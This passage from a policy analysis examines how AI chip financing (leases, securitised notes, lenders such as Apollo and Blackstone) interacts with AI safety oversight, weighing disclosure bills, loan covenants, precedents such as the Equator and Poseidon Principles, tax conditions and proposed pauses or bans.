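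The *AI Bubble Transparency Act*, which Warren and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced in June, would have OFR collect much more data. OFR would have 180 days to order financial companies to report the size, interest rate, term and collateral of their AI debt, and the borrower's total liabilities, including those off its balance sheet. It could exempt banks with less than $10 billion in assets and companies with less than $500 million of AI exposure. A public report would follow within a year, and the raw data would go to the leaders of two congressional committees.

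Even this bill might not identify the labs. If Apollo's insurer reported its A2 notes, it would list AI XPV Platform as the issuer and racks of chips as the collateral. Nothing in the list requires the insurer to name Anthropic as the tenant, or to say how many chips there are and where. But OFR's director could ask for any other information needed to evaluate the exposure. If the director added the tenant and the site to the form, the data would partly show who will have compute. Using the data to enforce AI rules would be harder, because lenders would have supplied it for a different purpose and the courts might object.

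Other officials are moving the opposite way, with proposed bank capital rules that would lower the minimum capital for certain securitisations and corporate loans. This could encourage banks to finance more private credit (Volkova, *Proposed bank capital rules could deepen private credit ties*, 2026). In a May letter to Bessent and the SEC's chairman, Warren argued that deregulation was making financial crises harder to spot (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Presses Bessent, Atkins*, 2026). WilmerHale expects more oversight when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. They can then hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the administration's help, but they still need the president's signature to pass either bill.

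The deeper limitation is that financial supervisors' job is to judge whether a loan is likely to be repaid and whether a default would spread. A lab that sells a dangerous model in strong demand may be an excellent borrower until something goes wrong.

### What lenders already know

Lenders and lessors know more about some labs' chips than the government does. The lenders behind Anthropic's June deal release money only as racks arrive, so someone has to confirm each delivery to them. Normally, equipment lenders can also inspect the equipment, and borrowers need their permission to move it.

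Lenders to developers also have rights over the buildings. ArentFox Schiff finds that lenders to the parent companies of data-centre projects typically receive regular reports, set financial tests, control where cash goes and approve material changes to the main contracts. As guarantors, Broadcom and Google can take over leases they support.

An American lender with a claim on equipment normally files a public notice with a state government, naming the borrower and describing the collateral, so that other lenders know the claim exists. The descriptions are often too broad to show how many chips there are, and when the borrower is an SPV, its name may not reveal which company is leasing the chips. Congress or the states could require more detail in notices for AI chips. That would create something close to the registry that Sastry and colleagues proposed, at least for chips used as collateral.

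### Could a loan require safety tests?

Location verification would be the easiest condition to add, because lenders have their own reasons to want it. They need to find the chips to repossess them, and chips moved abroad in breach of export controls may be worthless as collateral. A loan agreement could require the borrower to use chips that regularly report their approximate location, and the lender could report any discrepancies to the Commerce Department, which enforces the controls.

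Requiring incident reports would also fit existing practice. Borrowers often have to tell lenders promptly about lawsuits, accidents and anything else that might affect repayment. A lease could extend this duty to serious AI incidents, using a definition from a law such as California's, passed in 2025, which requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. But a lender would have little idea what to do with the report, so the clause would help mainly if a copy went to a regulator or an outside evaluator.

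Safety evaluations are the hardest requirement to write into a loan. The borrower in Anthropic's chip deal is an SPV that owns racks and has no model to test, so the duty would have to be in the lease, which Anthropic signs. But a lease covers only some of a lab's chips, and the lab can train a model on one set and sell access to it on another. A lender would therefore have to make a company-wide promise a condition of renting some of the lab's chips.

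The contract would also need a believable penalty. Taking away the racks over a late safety test would reduce the lenders' income, so they would probably waive the breach. Many environmental loans raise the interest rate slightly when the borrower misses a target. An extra quarter of a point on the $24 billion of A2 notes would cost $60 million a year. In the earlier example, a lab lost $2.6 billion of revenue by delaying a model for three months, so it would pay the penalty and release the model.

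Withholding the next stage of the loan would be a stronger threat, since the sixteen stages of the June financing average about $2.2 billion each, but it would also hurt Broadcom, which wants to sell the racks. Still, an investor that can tie its funding to revenue targets, as Google can with Anthropic, could release money only after an outside evaluator had finished its tests.

### What happened with pipelines and ships

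Banks have tried to attach public standards to private loans before. Ten banks launched the Equator Principles in 2003 for lending to large projects such as dams and pipelines. Members agree to apply standards based on those of the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's arm for private business. Borrowers accept the members' standards in their loan contracts, and independent experts check the riskiest projects. More than a hundred institutions eventually joined.

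There is limited evidence that the principles changed what anyone built. *Banking on the Equator* (Scholtens and Dam, 2007) found that banks that had joined had stronger social and environmental policies than banks that had not. But responsible banks may be more likely to join, and a bank's policies are weak evidence of how a particular project was built.

The Dakota Access oil pipeline was a hard test of the scheme, because most of the banks that financed it in 2016 were members. The Standing Rock Sioux Tribe said the authorities had not properly consulted it, and protests drew worldwide attention. Several banks sold their shares of the loan, but the other lenders stayed and the pipeline opened in 2017. The protests later led the members to strengthen their rules on consulting indigenous peoples. Four of the largest American banks left the scheme in 2024.

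The Poseidon Principles, which a group of banks launched in 2019, take a narrower approach to ships. Each bank collects fuel data from the shipowners it lends to and publishes how far its portfolio is from a path based on the climate targets of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations shipping agency. Large ships already have to report their fuel use under IMO rules, so the loan contract only has to require a copy of that data.

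This has produced comparable figures that banks did not publish before. Whether it has reduced ships' emissions is less clear. A bank with a poor score faces no penalty, and after the IMO tightened its targets in 2023, the banks' portfolios were on average well above the new path. Fuel prices and the IMO's own efficiency rules changed over the same years, so the effect of the banks' disclosures is hard to isolate. Shipowners can also borrow elsewhere, including from Chinese leasing companies.

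Both schemes borrowed a standard that a public body had already written. AI lenders have no equivalent. Labs choose many of their own tests and thresholds, and agreeing on how to measure a model's danger would be much harder than calculating tonnes of fuel. Lenders are unlikely to invent a standard themselves, so it would probably make sense for a government to require certain evaluations first and for lenders then to ask for proof of them, as they now do with building permits.

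One advantage of AI lending over ship lending is that a handful of asset managers and guarantors arranged most of the largest deals. An agreement among Apollo, Blackstone, Broadcom, Google and Nvidia would therefore cover a large share of the borrowed chips, but those companies would have to want one.

### Whose side would the lenders take?

Lenders have reason to care about a lab's safety because a disaster, or a government's reaction to one, could end the lab's sales. By Jensen and Meckling's argument, lenders should also be more cautious than owners, because lenders gain nothing extra if a gamble pays off.

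This caution would probably be weak. Suppose a lender has $10 billion outstanding and would lose half of it in a default. If better testing cut the chance of default by 0.2 percentage points a year, the lender would save $10 million a year on average, so it might lower the interest rate by 0.1 percentage points. The borrower's saving would be far too small to cover the cost of a three-month delay. The lender's calculation also leaves out the harm a disaster would do to everyone else.

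Lenders would also have reason to oppose a long pause, since the rent comes from selling AI. Their attitude would depend on who paused. If one lab stopped alone, it could lose customers to its rivals while still owing rent. If every lab stopped training new models but kept selling existing ones, no lab would fall behind, and each could rent less short-term compute or use its research chips to serve customers. Lenders whose notes fall due within five years might do quite well from such a pause. The owners of buildings with twenty-year leases would worry more, because they need demand to keep growing into the 2040s.

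Politicians might hesitate to restrict AI labs if millions of retired teachers and annuity holders, like the lenders, depended on the rent the labs pay. New York and Pennsylvania state pension plans have invested in Blue Owl's $7 billion digital infrastructure fund, according to the senators' January letter.

Something similar happened with tobacco. In 1998, cigarette makers agreed to pay American states large sums every year, and some states sold bonds backed by the money. In 2003, a judge in Illinois ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal against a verdict, and the company warned that it might miss its next payment to the states. To protect the payments, more than 30 states, including some that had sued the industry, supported the company's request for a smaller bond, and the judge reduced it.

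The evidence from AI is mixed so far. In June, the government ordered Anthropic's best models off sale despite the company's chip financing a few days earlier. New York enacted a safety law for large AI developers in December 2025, when its pension plan was already invested in Blue Owl's fund. But neither action threatened many savers, because the June order was brief and New York's law requires safety plans and incident reports, not a halt. A proposal for a long pause would be a better test if it came after pension funds and insurers had bought several times as much of the debt.

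Exposure to AI debt can also make politicians want more oversight. In her letter, Warren cites pension savers as a reason to investigate. But she wants to protect them from defaults, which a pause could cause.

### Money that can go elsewhere

A loan condition binds only the parties that sign it. Google can pay for much of its compute out of advertising profits, and Anthropic raised more than $100 billion by selling shares in November. If lenders demanded strict safety terms, the richest companies could avoid them by using other funding, and the burden would fall on smaller labs and on OpenAI. Labs could also offer a slightly higher interest rate to a lender with looser safety terms.

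That lender might be foreign. A Gulf sovereign wealth fund could buy notes that an American insurer had refused, and no American insurance regulator would review the purchase. Moving the data centre abroad is much harder than finding a foreign lender, because a new site needs permits and power, and exporting the most advanced chips to many countries requires American permission.

Rules attached to the building or the chips would therefore be harder to escape than rules attached to the lender. For example, a tax bill from Senator Mark Warner, also a sponsor of the AUDIT AI Act, would let large AI data centres claim bonus depreciation only if they met efficiency and sustainability standards, according to Capitol Releases. Bonus depreciation lets an owner deduct the cost of equipment from its taxable income at once instead of over several years.

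The tax break gives the government some influence, but not much. At a 21 percent tax rate, the owner of $10 billion of chips eventually saves $2.1 billion whether it deducts the price in the first year or evenly over five. Deducting it all in the first year is worth about $0.2 billion more at 6 percent interest, or 2 percent of the price. Warner's conditions concern energy and water. Congress could write similar ones for chip security or outside safety tests, but an owner in a hurry might give up the 2 percent to avoid them.

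### Direct orders and the rent

Governments can also oversee the labs directly. According to the law firm King & Spalding, Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary framework in June 2026 that lets labs submit their most capable models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release. Warner's proposed Secure AI Act would make access to the models compulsory, but it would not require government approval for a release or force a lab to fix problems that testers find.

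Neither would change what a lab owes. If testing fits into the schedule, revenue does not change either. If testing delays a model by a month, the lab in the earlier example, with sales of $5 billion a month, would lose about $1.3 billion over the quarter, compared with compute bills of $17.7 billion. The lab could bear that loss, which is much smaller than the loss from the three-month delay.

The June export-control order was far blunter, although it barely shows in Anthropic's accounts. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an analysis in Lawfare, argues that such interventions amount to licensing, even though the executive order denies this. An unwritten licence is worse for a lender than a written one because nobody can estimate when the government will withdraw it.

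Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would have a much larger effect. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026) argues that the bill would cover models already on sale. If so, a lab could lose most of its revenue at once. If the ban applied only to future models, the lab could keep selling its current ones and might be able to pay its rent for several years, but it would have leased far more compute than it needed.

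The rent would probably remain due in either case. Long equipment leases commonly contain a "hell or high water" clause, which requires the tenant to pay whatever happens. A lab might argue that a ban had made the contract pointless, but courts rarely accept that argument when the tenant could still use or sublet the equipment. If the lab went bankrupt, its lenders would turn to Broadcom, Google or Nvidia for payment, so those companies would have billions of dollars at stake and a reason to lobby against the bill.

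Congress could weaken that opposition by deciding in advance who would pay. A law that ordered a pause could also postpone rent and add the missed months to the end of each lease. For the June chips, six months of the illustrative rent is about $3.5 billion, and a year's interest on that sum at 5.75 percent is $0.2 billion. The lenders would wait longer for their money but lose little if the lab could pay when the pause ended and the chips had not become obsolete.

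The parties could write the same protection into their leases without a new law. Project Jupiter's lease may already let Oracle put off rent for up to three years because of power delays. Some Caribbean governments have bonds that let them postpone payments after a hurricane, and Grenada did so in 2024. Lenders accept a hurricane as a trigger because the borrower can't cause one, and they would probably accept a government order on similar terms, for a price. A clause that a lab could trigger under its own safety policy would encourage more caution, but lenders would be much harder to persuade because they would fear that the lab would claim a safety problem whenever it was short of cash.
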